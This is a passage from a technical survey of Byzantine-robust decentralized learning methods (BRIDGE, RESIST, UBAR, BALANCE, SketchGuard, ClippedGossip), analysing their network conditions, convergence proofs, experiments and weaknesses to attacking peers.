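One Byzantine value, the 5, survived the trimming in the first case. It does limited harm because it lies between two honest values that the peer dropped, 2 and 6, and equals ¼·2 + ¾·6. The peer's average therefore equals a weighted average of honest values only, with weight 1/4 each on 8, 3 and 4, 1/16 on 2 and 3/16 on 6. Surviving Byzantine values can always be replaced in this way. If m of them survive, at most b − m of the b values dropped at each end are Byzantine, so at least m are honest. Every survivor therefore lies between an honest value dropped at the low end and one dropped at the high end.

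So the attackers cannot introduce a value outside the honest range. They can still influence which honest neighbours' values are used, and here the neighbour with value 7 got no weight. If this happens at many peers at once, information may stop flowing between parts of the network.

### The reduced-graph condition

The assumption that rules this out treats each link as two one-way links. A reduced graph is what remains after removing all Byzantine peers and their links, and then any b of the remaining incoming links at each honest peer. A source component is a set of peers that each have a directed path to every other peer in the graph. The assumption requires every reduced graph to contain a source component of at least b + 1 peers. This means that whichever b honest neighbours each peer ignores, information from at least b + 1 honest peers can still reach all the others.

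A small network shows how a graph can fail. Honest peers A, B and C form a triangle, and so do D, E and F. The links A–D, B–E and C–F join the triangles. A Byzantine peer Z is linked to all six, and b = 1. The honest subgraph is connected, and each honest peer has four neighbours. But removing Z, and then each honest peer's incoming link from the other triangle, leaves two separate triangles. No peer can reach all the others, so this reduced graph has no source component.

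Trimming fails here. Suppose A, B and C hold 0, D, E and F hold 10, and no peer takes gradient steps. Z sends 0 to the first triangle and 10 to the second. A receives 0, 0, 0 and 10, drops one 0 and the 10, and stays at 0. D receives 10, 10, 10 and 0 and stays at 10. The other four peers also keep their values, so the triangles never agree.

The network meets the condition if each peer has links to two peers in the other triangle instead of one. The honest subgraph is then the two-castle network of the previous section. After the removals, every honest peer still has three incoming links, so any group that receives nothing from outside must contain at least four peers, namely one peer and its three sources. Six peers are too few for two such groups, so a single group of at least four reaches everyone, which is more than the two peers the condition requires.

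The condition also requires every peer to have at least 2b + 1 neighbours. Suppose an honest peer has only 2b neighbours and b of them are Byzantine. Removing those and the b remaining incoming links stops any other peer from reaching it, so any source component would contain only that peer, fewer than the required b + 1. The minimum applies to every peer because nobody knows which peers are Byzantine. Meeting the minimum is not enough. In the two joined triangles, each honest peer has four neighbours when the minimum is three, and the condition still fails.

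This requirement is hard to meet when b is large. If 10 of 50 peers may be Byzantine, every peer needs 21 neighbours, even if none of its own are Byzantine, because the proof allows for all ten being neighbours of the same peer. Yang and Bajwa mention that one could set b to suit an average neighbourhood instead, but this would lose the worst-case guarantee.

Checking the condition is harder still. Suppose a network has 50 peers, two of them Byzantine, and each of the 48 honest peers has 24 honest neighbours. With b = 2, each honest peer can lose two of its links to honest neighbours in 276 ways, which makes 276⁴⁸ reduced graphs, more than 10¹¹⁷, for a single placement of the attackers. No efficient test is known. The Rutgers group ran its experiments on random graphs in which every peer had more than 2b neighbours, because it had observed that such graphs often satisfy the condition.

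### Why the peers agree

Because honest values alone determine each trimmed average, the proof can leave the Byzantine peers out. Fix one coordinate and list the honest peers' values in a vector x(t). One round of BRIDGE is then

x(t+1) = Y(t) x(t) − ηₜ g(t)

where g(t) holds the gradient components and Y(t) the weights from the rewriting above. Each row of Y(t) sums to one, but the columns generally do not. The matrix changes from round to round and from coordinate to coordinate, and the attackers influence it. No peer needs to know it.

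Without gradient steps, the values after many rounds are the product of all these matrices times the starting values. Under the reduced-graph condition, the rows of the product become identical, so every honest peer holds the same weighted average of the starting values, with influence weights pᵢ that sum to one. The gradient steps pull the peers apart again in each round, but the steps shrink, so the disagreement falls in proportion to √d·ηₜ, which is √d/t if the step size is proportional to 1/t. This part of the proof needs bounded gradients but not convex losses or i.i.d. data. ByRDiE has the same consensus rate when T = 1.

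The constants hidden in that rate are enormous. After τ rounds of averaging, the proof bounds the remaining difference between rows by

(1 − 1/(2D − 2b + 1)^ν)^(τ/ν)

where D is the largest number of neighbours and ν is the number of reduced graphs times the number of honest peers. The two-castle network with six honest peers, no attacker and b = 1 has 4⁶ = 4,096 reduced graphs, so ν is 24,576 and the number in the outer brackets is 1 − 7^(−24,576). By this bound, agreement would take longer than any computer could run, although a single exchange with trimming already cut the gap between the castles to a third. The theorem establishes that peers eventually agree, and is no guide to how soon.

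### Why the shared model is a good one

Both papers cite an earlier result that no algorithm can exactly minimise the average of the honest peers' losses once b is at least 1. ByRDiE and BRIDGE are therefore designed to find the model x* with the lowest expected loss on the distribution that produced the data instead. For this they assume that all data are i.i.d.

The BRIDGE proof bounds a peer's distance from x* by the sum of four distances, using three models that no peer holds. The first, v, is the model the peers would agree on if they stopped taking gradient steps. The second, u, is the previous v after a gradient step on the honest peers' data, weighted by the influence weights pᵢ. The third, z, is the previous v after the same step with the gradient of the expected loss instead.

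| Distance | Cause | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's model to v | disagreement | falls in proportion to √d·ηₜ |
| v to u | peers compute gradients at their own models, not at v | at most ηₜ times a constant times the disagreement |
| u to z | each peer has only s examples | of order ηₜ·√(d·Σpᵢ²/s) |
| z to x* | training is unfinished | smaller than the distance from the previous v to x* by a factor 1 − cηₜ |

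Here c measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. More rounds remove all the error except what comes from limited data. The remaining distance is of order √(d·Σpᵢ²/s)/c, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof needs i.i.d. data to bound the distance from u to z. The weights pᵢ are unknown, differ between coordinates, and depend partly on what the attackers send. With i.i.d. data, any weighted average of the local losses has the same expected gradient, so the weights do not matter much. With heterogeneous data, the weights change the objective, as on the line of four in the previous section, and trimming lets an attacker shift them deliberately.

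Even with i.i.d. data, unequal weights reduce the effective number of examples. If each peer has s examples, the honest peers learn as if they had s/Σpᵢ² in total. For example, four honest peers with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have Σpᵢ² = 0.3, which gives about 3.3s effective examples instead of 4s. The effective number lies between s, the same as training alone, and s times the number of honest peers. The proof has to use the most unequal weights that arise in any round or coordinate, and the papers do not give these for a given network, so the proven advantage over training alone could be small.

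ByRDiE's guarantees have the same form, for convex losses with a strictly convex regulariser (an added term that penalises large parameters). When T is unlimited, so that peers solve each single-number problem fully, the number of sweeps needed to bring the expected loss within ε of its minimum grows as 1/ε, provided the peers have enough data. For T = 1, Yang and Bajwa prove that the models converge to x* as the number of rounds and the amount of data grow, but they don't give a convergence rate.

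### From the 2019 preprint to the 2022 paper

The 2019 preprint contains one algorithm, which uses the trimmed mean with full local gradients, and a proof for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2022) expanded the preprint under the same title, making BRIDGE a framework in which a peer can use any of four screening rules. They named the original rule BRIDGE-T.

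| Variant | Screening rule | Fewest neighbours it can run with |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 2b + 1 |
| BRIDGE-M | coordinate-wise median | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum | b + 3 |
| BRIDGE-B | repeated Krum, then trimmed mean, as in Bulyan | the larger of 4b and 3b + 2, plus 1 |

For BRIDGE-M and BRIDGE-K, the last column gives the condition for a peer to be able to compute the rule, which is much weaker than the condition for the rule to be safe. With b + 3 neighbours, Krum scores each model by its distance to the nearest other model. If two colluding peers send identical models, those models score zero and the honest peer adopts that model. The variants that use Krum also require more computation, since a peer must compare every pair of models it holds.

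All the convergence theorems concern BRIDGE-T. The new one covers nonconvex losses that are strongly convex within a large enough region around every stationary point, where the gradient of the expected loss is zero. This condition excludes saddle points, which are common in the losses of neural networks. The peers must also start close enough to the point they are to converge to, and the data must still be i.i.d.

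### What the experiments found

In the experiments on ByRDiE and BRIDGE, the Byzantine peers broadcast random numbers. In the main ByRDiE test, 50 peers, ten of them Byzantine, learned to tell handwritten fives from eights with a linear classifier. Each honest peer had only 10 to 30 images. ByRDiE was more accurate than training alone, and decentralized gradient descent with plain averaging failed. In random networks of 20 peers, accuracy and agreement both declined as b rose from 1 to 4. From b = 5 on, many of the networks had peers with too few neighbours to run the algorithm.

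Yang and Bajwa also trained a very small neural network to classify iris flowers on ten peers, one of them Byzantine. Over 200 trials, ByRDiE took 19 sweeps on average to reach 95% accuracy, while plain averaging never reached it. Coordinate descent on one machine with no attacker took 17 sweeps on average.

The 2019 preprint compared both algorithms on all ten digits. For the linear classifier, 100 peers shared 60,000 images, each pair had a link with probability 1/2, and ten peers were Byzantine. For the convolutional neural network, there were ten peers, one of them Byzantine, with 500 images each. These peers used Adam, a variant of SGD, on batches of 50 images, which the theory does not cover.

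| Method | Attack | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | no | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Training alone | – | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| Plain averaging | yes | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| ByRDiE | yes | 89.2% | not tested |
| BRIDGE | yes | 89.3% | 95.8% |

With ten digits, an accuracy of 10.3% is about what guessing would achieve. The attack lowered BRIDGE's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and BRIDGE kept most of the benefit of cooperation. ByRDiE was as accurate as BRIDGE on the linear classifier but needed far more communication. In a later comparison with two Byzantine peers in the network, Fang, Yang and Bajwa reported that ByRDiE took thousands of times longer to reach the final solution.

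Fang, Yang and Bajwa then compared the four variants on 50 peers. Without an attack and with b = 1, the linear classifier reached 87.8% with plain averaging, 87.6% with BRIDGE-T, 87.3% with BRIDGE-M, 86.9% with BRIDGE-K and 83.1% with BRIDGE-B. According to them, BRIDGE-T did best of the four because it keeps information from more neighbours. When two or four peers were Byzantine, plain averaging failed, but all four variants still learned usable models.

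With more attackers, the required number of neighbours limited which variants could run. At a link probability of 1/2, BRIDGE-T could not run with 18 Byzantine peers, and only BRIDGE-M could run with 24. When they could run, BRIDGE-T and BRIDGE-M performed about equally well and BRIDGE-K slightly worse. The median coped with 24 attackers among 50 peers, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle cleverer attacks, because independent random values tend to scatter, while colluding peers could all push the median in the same direction. The data were also i.i.d., so the test could not show the median's weakness on heterogeneous data.

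BRIDGE-T and BRIDGE-M came close to the accuracy of centralized training when used to train a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with two and with four Byzantine peers. BRIDGE-K got stuck at a poor solution in the same tests.

One set of tests dropped the i.i.d. assumption by giving all the images of each digit to just five of the 50 peers, which trained the linear classifier with BRIDGE-T. Accuracy matched the i.i.d. case with zero or two attackers but fell by about nine percentage points with four, as did the accuracy of a rival method that does not trim. Accuracy did not drop this way when each peer held two digits and each digit was spread over ten peers. "BRIDGE: Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Gradient Descent" attributes the drop to the worst case, in which all four attackers hold the same digit and 80% of its images are lost. Random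 placement would produce that case about once in 4,600 draws, so the explanation fits only if the attackers were placed deliberately.

### RESIST: several trimming rounds per gradient step

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trimmed mean but changes the threat model to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which every peer is honest and the attacker alters messages as they travel over the links. The standard Byzantine model rules out such tampering. Here, b is the largest number of incoming links at any one peer that the attacker may control in the same round. The attacker can switch to other links in every round.

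Suppose a peer has seven neighbours and the attacker alters the message on a different one of its links in each of seven rounds. In RESIST this is an attack with b = 1, so in each round the peer needs to drop only the largest and smallest values in each coordinate. If the analysis treated every link ever attacked as permanently bad, the peer would have no trustworthy links left. The Byzantine model corresponds to the special case in which the compromised links stay the same throughout.

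RESIST works in blocks of J rounds. In the first J − 1 rounds, peers only exchange models and take trimmed means. In the last round, each peer takes one gradient step on its own data, which involves no messages that an attacker could alter. With J = 2, RESIST is essentially BRIDGE-T with a fixed step size, except that each peer computes the gradient at the model it has just averaged instead of the one it broadcast.

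A larger J lets the peers come closer together before each gradient step. In the two-castle network without an attack, three trimming rounds reduce a gap of 10 to 3.33, then 1.11, then 0.37. A larger J also saves computation. In 12 rounds of communication, a peer computes 12 gradients with J = 2 and four with J = 4. ByRDiE's T has a similar purpose, but a peer in ByRDiE computes a gradient component in every inner step. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Fang, Dixit and colleagues found that raising J could speed up convergence, up to a point that depended on the problem.

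The new threat has no Byzantine peers to remove, so the network condition is now based on every graph formed by deleting exactly 2b incoming links at each peer. Peers still need many neighbours. Because the attacker can move between links, the analysis also required proving new versions of the consensus results behind BRIDGE.

The convergence guarantees are broader than BRIDGE's. With a fixed step size, the error shrinks by a constant factor per gradient step until it reaches a residual level, both for strongly convex losses and for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. For other smooth nonconvex losses, the theorems bound the size of the gradient instead. Peers may have heterogeneous data, but the residual error then grows with the differences between their losses, and the peers minimise a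 weighted average of those losses with weights they do not choose. In the strongly convex case, the error vanishes if all the local losses are the same. The results on accuracy for unseen data still require i.i.d. data.

RedGraf, a framework by Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2025), has a similar guarantee against Byzantine peers for strongly convex losses. The remaining error depends on how far apart the honest peers' individual optima are. According to Fang, Dixit and colleagues, RedGraf's theorem for the trimmed mean applies to models with many parameters only if the loss has nearly the same curvature in all directions. One of RedGraf's other rules applies three filters to the models each round, including one based on distance, and tolerates only a third as many attackers as trimming does on the same network.

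## How do MOZI and later methods test neighbours against a peer's own model and data?

BRIDGE compares the values a peer receives with one another, so it cannot work once half of a peer's neighbours are Byzantine. Other rules that only compare neighbours face a similar limit, since a colluding majority can look more consistent than the honest minority. But a peer can also test its neighbours against its own model and data, which they cannot alter. Guo and colleagues built a defence on this idea in 2020, which they called MOZI in the first version of their paper and UBAR (uniform Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule) in later versions.

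### A distance test and a loss test

In UBAR, each honest peer i sends its model xᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs. It draws a batch of its own data and computes its model's loss and gradient gᵢ on that batch. Then it does the following:

1. Distance test: keep the fraction h of neighbours whose models lie nearest to xᵢ, where h is the assumed share of honest neighbours.
2. Loss test: compute the loss of each kept model on the same batch, and discard those with a higher loss than xᵢ.
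3. Average the survivors with equal weights. If there are none, use the model with the lowest loss among those that passed the distance test.
4. Combine the result Rᵢ with its own model and take a gradient step:

xᵢ (new) = α xᵢ + (1 − α) Rᵢ − η gᵢ

The number α sets how much the peer relies on itself. Guo and colleagues used ½.

For example, suppose each model is a single number x, the peer's model is 8, and the loss on its batch is ½(x − 5)², so its own loss is 4.5. It has five neighbours and h = 0.6, so it keeps the three whose models are closest to 8.

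| Neighbour | Model | Distance | Batch loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 7 | 1 | 2 | averaged |
| B (honest) | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | averaged |
| C (honest) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 | fails distance test |
| D (Byzantine) | 9.5 | 1.5 | 10.125 | fails loss test |
| E (Byzantine) | −50 | 58 | 1,512.5 | fails distance test |

The average of A and B is 6.5, and averaging that with the peer's own 8 gives 7.25. The gradient at 8 is 3, so a step of size 0.1 brings the new model to 6.95. The peer never computes the losses of C and E, so it misses C, an honest model that fits the batch better than the peer's own.

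The fallback applies when the peer's own model is very good on the batch. If the peer held 5, its own loss would be 0, and it would keep A, B and C, but none would pass the loss test. It would then take B, which has the lowest loss, and move to 5.5. The fallback keeps information flowing between peers, but it also means a peer always gives its neighbours a weight of 1 − α, however bad their models are.

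If at least a fraction h of the neighbours are honest, no model that passes the distance test can be farther away than the farthest honest neighbour's, because the honest neighbours alone could fill all the places. When the loss is convex, the loss test also guarantees that the average of the models that pass does at least as well on the batch as the peer's own model, because each of them does. This guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

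### What the tests cost

Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of received models, so their computation grows with the square of the number of neighbours. UBAR compares each neighbour's model only with the peer's own, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours times the number of parameters. The loss test takes the most computation because the peer must run each remaining model on its batch. UBAR reduces this work by first discarding models that are far from the peer's own.

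Guo and colleagues timed one round on CIFAR-10 with 30 peers and a link probability of 0.4, which gives each peer about 12 neighbours. Aggregation took 0.55 seconds with UBAR, 4.36 seconds with Krum and 16.22 seconds with Bulyan. The coordinate-wise median and BRIDGE were slightly faster than UBAR.

### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They reported the accuracy of the worst honest peer, a stricter measure than the average. They first tested the rules without an attack, varying the network size (30, 40 and 50 peers) and then the link probability (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6). UBAR, Krum and Bulyan matched plain averaging as the network grew. The median and BRIDGE did worse, especially in larger networks, and at a link probability of 0.6 neither produced a usable model.

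BRIDGE's poor result without an attack is hard to reconcile with the Rutgers group's tests, in which it performed nearly as well as centralized training on CIFAR-10. Each group ran the other methods in its own set-up, so neither comparison is conclusive.

To test the attacks, Guo and colleagues started with 30 honest peers and added Byzantine peers until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. Every honest peer used h = 0.4.

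| What the Byzantine peers send | UBAR | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | matches training without attackers at every ratio | Krum fails at 50%; median, Bulyan and BRIDGE are unreliable |
| Their models with the sign reversed | same | Bulyan and BRIDGE fail from 30%, Krum and the median at 50% |
| Models crafted to resemble honest ones (the attack from the Bulyan paper) | same | median and BRIDGE fail from 10%, all fail at 50% |

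The other rules were unlikely to do well at 50%, because they all need a majority of honest models. The results at 10% and 30% are more informative, and there UBAR also did at least as well as every alternative.

### Does UBAR tolerate any number of Byzantine peers?

In the 2022 journal version, Guo and colleagues state that UBAR lets each honest peer train a correct model with "an arbitrary number of faulty nodes", but the method requires that the honest subgraph is connected, the data are i.i.d., and each peer knows roughly what share of its neighbours are honest. They leave the question of how to choose h without knowing this share outside their work. Their experiments used h = 0.4, which allows for up to 60% Byzantine neighbours, and never exceeded that limit.

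Setting h too high or too low causes problems. With ten neighbours and h = 0.4, a peer keeps four models. If only two neighbours are honest, at least two of the four models come from attackers, and the loss test must reject them. If all ten are honest, the peer discards six good models every round.

Even when h is correct, Byzantine neighbours can keep honest models out of the average. Suppose six of the ten neighbours are Byzantine, so that h = 0.4 is correct, and each of the six returns a copy of the peer's own model, which the standard threat model allows. The copies have distance zero, so they take all four places. Their loss equals the peer's own, so they also pass the loss test. The average is then the peer's own model, and the peer trains alone, without using the models from its four honest neighbours. The attackers could also add a small harmful shift to their copies. The fallback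 would then accept one of them even if all four failed the loss test.

A convergence proof would have to deal with such cases. The first version of the paper, which still used the name MOZI, contains a theorem that bounds each honest peer's distance from the best model x*:

‖xᵢ − x*‖ ≤ 2D/(1 − α) + ηD′/(1 − α) + C

This is the limit after many rounds. D bounds the distance between any two honest models, D′ bounds the difference between their gradients, and C is the error honest peers would have without attackers. For α = ½ the bound is 4D + 2ηD′ + C, which does not shrink with further training.

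The proof also assumes most of what it needs to show. It assumes that honest models stay within D of one another even when the network is under attack, then derives a weaker bound on their disagreement, 6D + 2ηD′ for α = ½. It also assumes that honest models always perform better than Byzantine ones on the true data distribution, so the loss test succeeds almost by definition. The final preprint, from October 2021, has no convergence theorem but keeps the claim about arbitrary numbers. He and colleagues also say that the method has no convergence proof.

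The experimental evidence is mixed. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested UBAR on MNIST with 20 peers and told each honest peer its true number of Byzantine neighbours. (This is a different Fang from the one who worked on BRIDGE and RESIST.) When Byzantine peers trained on poisoned data, two of them were enough to raise the worst honest peer's error to 90%, the level of random guessing. Under several stronger-looking attacks with four attackers, the error stayed at 14%.

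*SketchGuard* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Azzedin, 2025) reports better results for UBAR in networks of 20 peers, tested against random noise and an attack that pushes models against the direction of honest training. In well-connected networks, the honest peers' average error stayed below 20% when 80% of the peers were Byzantine. On a ring, UBAR tolerated up to 40% Byzantine peers. UBAR can therefore tolerate a large Byzantine majority under some attacks but fail under others when a tenth of the peers are Byzantine.

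### Why the loss test rejects honest neighbours

The loss test measures how well a neighbour's model fits a peer's own data. With i.i.d. data, this is a fair estimate of how well the model fits everyone's data. With heterogeneous data, a model trained on the peer's own examples will usually fit them best, so the peer will reject honest neighbours because they learned something different.

The two-castle network, with three honest peers at 0 and three at 10, shows the extreme case. With h = ½, each peer's distance test keeps only the two neighbours from its own castle. Setting h = 1 switches the distance test off, but the peers still never move, because a model from the other castle has a loss of 100 and the peer's own has a loss of 0.

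Starting every peer at 5 does not prevent this, because the first gradient step moves one castle to 2.5 and the other to 7.5. A peer at 2.5 then computes a loss of 6.25 for its own model and 56.25 for a model from the other castle, so the two groups ignore each other's models from the second round on.

Fang and colleagues measured the effect in a less extreme setting. When about 80% of each peer's images came from a single digit, the worst peer's error without any attack was 14% with UBAR and 10% with plain averaging. When each peer held only three of the ten digits, it was 42% with UBAR and still 10% with plain averaging. A peer that learned only from its own three digits would get about 70% of the test images wrong, so peers learned something from each other under UBAR, but the defence removed much of the benefit of cooperation even without an attack. UBAR also failed on a dumbbell-shaped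 network in experiments by He and colleagues, which the next section describes.

Some kinds of heterogeneity do not have this effect. Rangwala and colleagues divided handwritten characters among peers by writer, and photographs of faces by person. On these datasets, UBAR's error was about 0.2 percentage points lower on average than that of their own method. A model trained on one person's handwriting can still classify another's fairly well, unlike a model trained without any sevens, which has a high loss on them.

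### BALANCE: a distance limit that shrinks

Fang and colleagues dropped both the loss test and the fixed fraction. In their method, BALANCE (Byzantine-robust averaging through local similarity in decentralization), peer i first trains locally to get yᵢ and exchanges models. It accepts neighbour j's model in round t of T if

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κt/T) · ‖yᵢ‖

and then averages:

xᵢ (new) = α yᵢ + (1 − α) · (mean of the accepted models)

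The limit on distance is a fraction of the length of the peer's own model. With the settings used by Fang and colleagues, γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, it starts at 30% of that length and ends at 11%. It shrinks because honest models should come closer together as training proceeds. The limit restricts both length and direction. At the start, an accepted model is between 0.7 and 1.3 times as long as the peer's own and points at most about 17 degrees away from it.

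Each neighbour passes or fails independently of the others, so a peer doesn't need to know how many are Byzantine. Echoing a peer's model back to it also does less damage than under UBAR, because the copies dilute the honest models in the average but cannot displace them. The formula doesn't specify what happens when no neighbour passes. The first version of SketchGuard, which builds on BALANCE, accepts the nearest neighbour in that case.

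BALANCE is also faster than UBAR. For a peer with 299 neighbours, Rangwala and colleagues measured 0.99 seconds of screening and averaging per round with BALANCE and 2.14 seconds with UBAR.

In the main MNIST tests, 20 peers had ten neighbours each and four peers were Byzantine. The table gives the error of the worst honest peer.

| Data at each peer | Attack | Plain averaging | UBAR | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
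| About 80% from one digit | none | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| About 80% from one digit | poisoned data ("Feature") | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| About 80% from one digit | designed against the trimmed mean | 91% | 14% | 11% |
| About 80% from one digit | designed against BALANCE | 90% | 14% | 11% |
| Three digits only | none | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| Three digits only | worst of seven attacks | 91% | 91% | 14% |

Peers that trained alone on the first kind of data had errors of up to 29%, so BALANCE kept most of the gain from cooperation. It also withstood the attack designed against it when 80% of the peers were Byzantine. When each peer had a 20% chance of dropping out of a round, BALANCE's error was at most 12%, while UBAR failed under three of the seven attacks.

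The shrinking limit contributed little. Replacing it with a constant limit raised the error under the attack designed against BALANCE only from 11% to 14%. Fang and colleagues suggest that attacks matter less late in training, when the limit is tightest. They tested this with the median and the attack designed against the trimmed mean. The error was 55% when the attack ran only in the first half of training and 38% when it ran only in the second half.

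### Why BALANCE accepts different data, and what can get through

BALANCE's good results on heterogeneous data depend on the length of the models, which is not directly related to how much the data differ. When the two castles are at 2.5 and 7.5, the limits are at most 0.75 and 2.25, so BALANCE separates the castles just as UBAR does. Adding 100 to every model and every optimum leaves the learning problem unchanged, but the castles are then at 102.5 and 107.5, the limits start at about 31 and 32, and every peer accepts every other. Neural networks probably resemble the second case, because peers start from the same random weights and training changes many of those weights only slightly.

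A wide limit also lets attackers' models through. In a revised version of their paper, Rangwala and colleagues placed Byzantine models at chosen distances from each receiving peer. The 50 peers, 30% of them Byzantine, were learning to classify handwritten characters into 47 classes. The average error was 29% when the malicious models lay just outside the limit and BALANCE rejected them, but 90% when they lay at 95% of the limit and BALANCE accepted them.

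These tests used γ = 2. Rangwala and colleagues call this BALANCE's published default, but Fang and colleagues used 0.3. With γ = 2, the initial limit is so wide that a peer would accept its own model with every sign reversed. Lowering γ reduced the damage from the same attack to 57% at γ = 1 and 34% at γ = 0.5. The weakness is therefore probably much smaller at 0.3, though a narrower limit also risks rejecting honest peers. Fang and colleagues found that errors rose when γ was too large or when κ made the limit shrink too fast.

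### What the convergence theorems for BALANCE establish

Fang and colleagues proved bounds for strongly convex and for non-convex losses. In the strongly convex case, a peer's expected loss after T rounds exceeds the minimum by at most

(1 − cη)ᵀ · (starting excess) + 2Lησ²/c + 2γGR(1 − α)/(cη)

The constants c and L are the least and greatest curvature of the loss, σ² bounds the batch noise, and G and R bound the lengths of the gradient and the model. The first term disappears with training, at the same rate as without attackers. The second term comes from batch noise. The third accounts for the worst models that can pass the distance test, and it remains however long the peers train.

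The step size η is in the denominator of the third term, so smaller steps make the guarantee worse. An accepted model can move a peer's model by an amount that does not depend on η, while the peer's own progress in each round is proportional to η. The shrinking limit does not improve the guarantee, because the proof uses its upper bound γ throughout.

The bound can be loose. For example, suppose a model is a number between −10 and 10 and the loss is ½(x − 5)². Then c = L = 1, R = 10 and G = 15. With γ = 0.3, α = ½ and the largest permitted step size of ¼, the third term is 180. The loss in this range never exceeds 112.5, so the bound adds no information in this case.

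The bound would be tightest at α = 1, when a peer ignores its neighbours and trains alone. Training alone can work here because Fang and colleagues assume i.i.d. data in the proofs, so each peer could find the right model by itself given enough examples. The theorem bounds the harm neighbours can do but doesn't show that they help, since the noise term contains σ² undivided by the number of peers. It also doesn't show that peers reach consensus.

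For non-convex losses, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

2 · (starting excess)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4γGR(1 − α)/η

and the last term again does not vanish.

The revised SketchGuard paper goes further, with bounds that allow for heterogeneous data and an attacker term that disappears if peers accept no Byzantine models. One theorem also includes a term that grows when the honest subgraph is poorly connected. However, that theorem again assumes consensus instead of proving it, since it supposes that disagreement among honest peers shrinks by a fixed factor each round, apart from a bounded addition.

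### Screening compressed sketches before fetching full models

In BALANCE, a peer needs every neighbour's full model, including the models it then rejects. In SketchGuard, a peer first receives a short summary of each neighbour's model, called a Count Sketch, and requests full models only from neighbours whose summaries are close enough to its own.

To make a sketch, a peer assigns each coordinate of its model to one of k buckets and gives it a random sign. It then adds up the signed values in each bucket. All peers use the same assignment and signs, so the difference between two sketches equals the sketch of the difference between the models.

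Suppose two models differ by (3, 1, −2, 2), which has a squared length of 18. Coordinates 1 and 3 go into one bucket, and 2 and 4 into the other. With signs +, +, −, −, the buckets contain 5 and −1, and the squared length of the sketch is 26. With all signs positive, it is 10. The average over all choices of sign is exactly 18. More buckets bring the squared length of a single sketch closer to the true value. In the revised experiments, Rangwala and colleagues compressed models of about 834,000 parameters to 400 numbers, so sending a sketch took 0.05% as much data as sending the model.

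The share of bandwidth saved is almost exactly the share of neighbours that the peer rejects. The 2025 version gives a reduction of 50–70%, assuming that peers reject 50–70% of their neighbours. In the revised version, with 30% Byzantine peers, SketchGuard transferred 30% less data than BALANCE under attacks whose models BALANCE rejects. It saved nothing without an attack or under two subtler attacks whose models BALANCE accepts.

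In the 2025 version, the sketching rule was public, and peers checked a fetched model only by recomputing its sketch. This was a serious flaw because many different models share one sketch. In the example with signs +, +, −, −, an attacker can add 100 to both coordinates 1 and 3 without changing the sketch, because the two changes cancel in their bucket. The 2025 paper contains a lemma stating that compression creates no new kinds of attack, but in the revised version, Rangwala and colleagues showed that this cancellation raised the error to 98% when 40% of the peers were Byzantine.

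They therefore added three protections. Each peer must commit to its model through a cryptographic fingerprint before anyone learns the random choices behind that round's sketches. After fetching a full model, a peer applies BALANCE's exact distance test to it. The peer also bans any neighbour whose model does not match its sketch. With all three protections, test error stayed within 0.3 percentage points of BALANCE's. Without the exact test, some models that attackers placed just outside the distance limit passed the sketch comparison and raised the error from 29% to 68%.

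The protections also increased computing time. The 2025 version reported 60% less computing time than BALANCE for a peer with 299 neighbours, whereas the revised one needs 3.6 to 5.1 times as much as BALANCE. The revised version still shortens rounds on slow connections when peers reject many neighbours. For a model of 60 million parameters and 299 neighbours, half of them rejected, Rangwala and colleagues measured 89 seconds of computation, compared with 25 for BALANCE, but 36 gigabytes of incoming data, compared with 72. At 50 megabits per second, a round takes 95 minutes instead of 191.

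In a test on 20 machines with emulated network delays and 30% Byzantine peers, a round took 21 seconds instead of 29. Without an attack, SketchGuard was 21% slower than BALANCE, because peers must wait for one another's commitments and sketches before sending any full models. The guarantees do not cover UBAR, which ranks its neighbours instead of comparing each with a fixed limit. UBAR's loss test would also still need the full models of all the neighbours it keeps.

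## How does ClippedGossip limit a neighbour's pull without rejecting it?

In ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, a peer uses every model it receives but first moves the distant ones closer to its own. Attackers and honest neighbours with unusual data therefore always keep some influence, but only a bounded amount. BALANCE, by contrast, gives a neighbour's model full weight just inside the distance limit and none just outside it.

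### From a server's rule to a peer's

Centered clipping, the server rule from Karimireddy and colleagues, needs a reference point close to the honest gradients, such as the server's previous aggregate. Peers share no aggregate, so in ClippedGossip peer i uses its own model as the reference point and weights the clipped differences by the mixing matrix:

xᵢ (new) = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · CLIP(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

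CLIP shortens any difference longer than the radius to that length. With a very large radius the update is ordinary gossip averaging, and with a radius of zero the peer ignores its neighbours. Wu and colleagues call the method self-centered clipping, the name He and colleagues first gave it. Gaucher and colleagues explain that working with differences helps because a peer that aggregates the received models directly, even with a robust rule, gets a biased estimate of the overall mean in a sparse network.

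The Byzantine neighbours of peer i can together move its model by at most δᵢτᵢ in one round, whatever they send, where δᵢ is their total weight and τᵢ is the clipping radius. On the line of four peers, D sent 586 and moved C from 10 to 200. With a radius of 5, C would treat D's message as 15 and B's model, which is 4, as 5, so C would stay at 10.

The peers in the two castles, where three hold 0 and three hold 10, no longer get stuck at those values either. With equal weights of 1/5 and a clipping radius of 5, each peer moves by 1 for each of its two neighbours in the other castle, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 in one exchange.

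### An example in two dimensions

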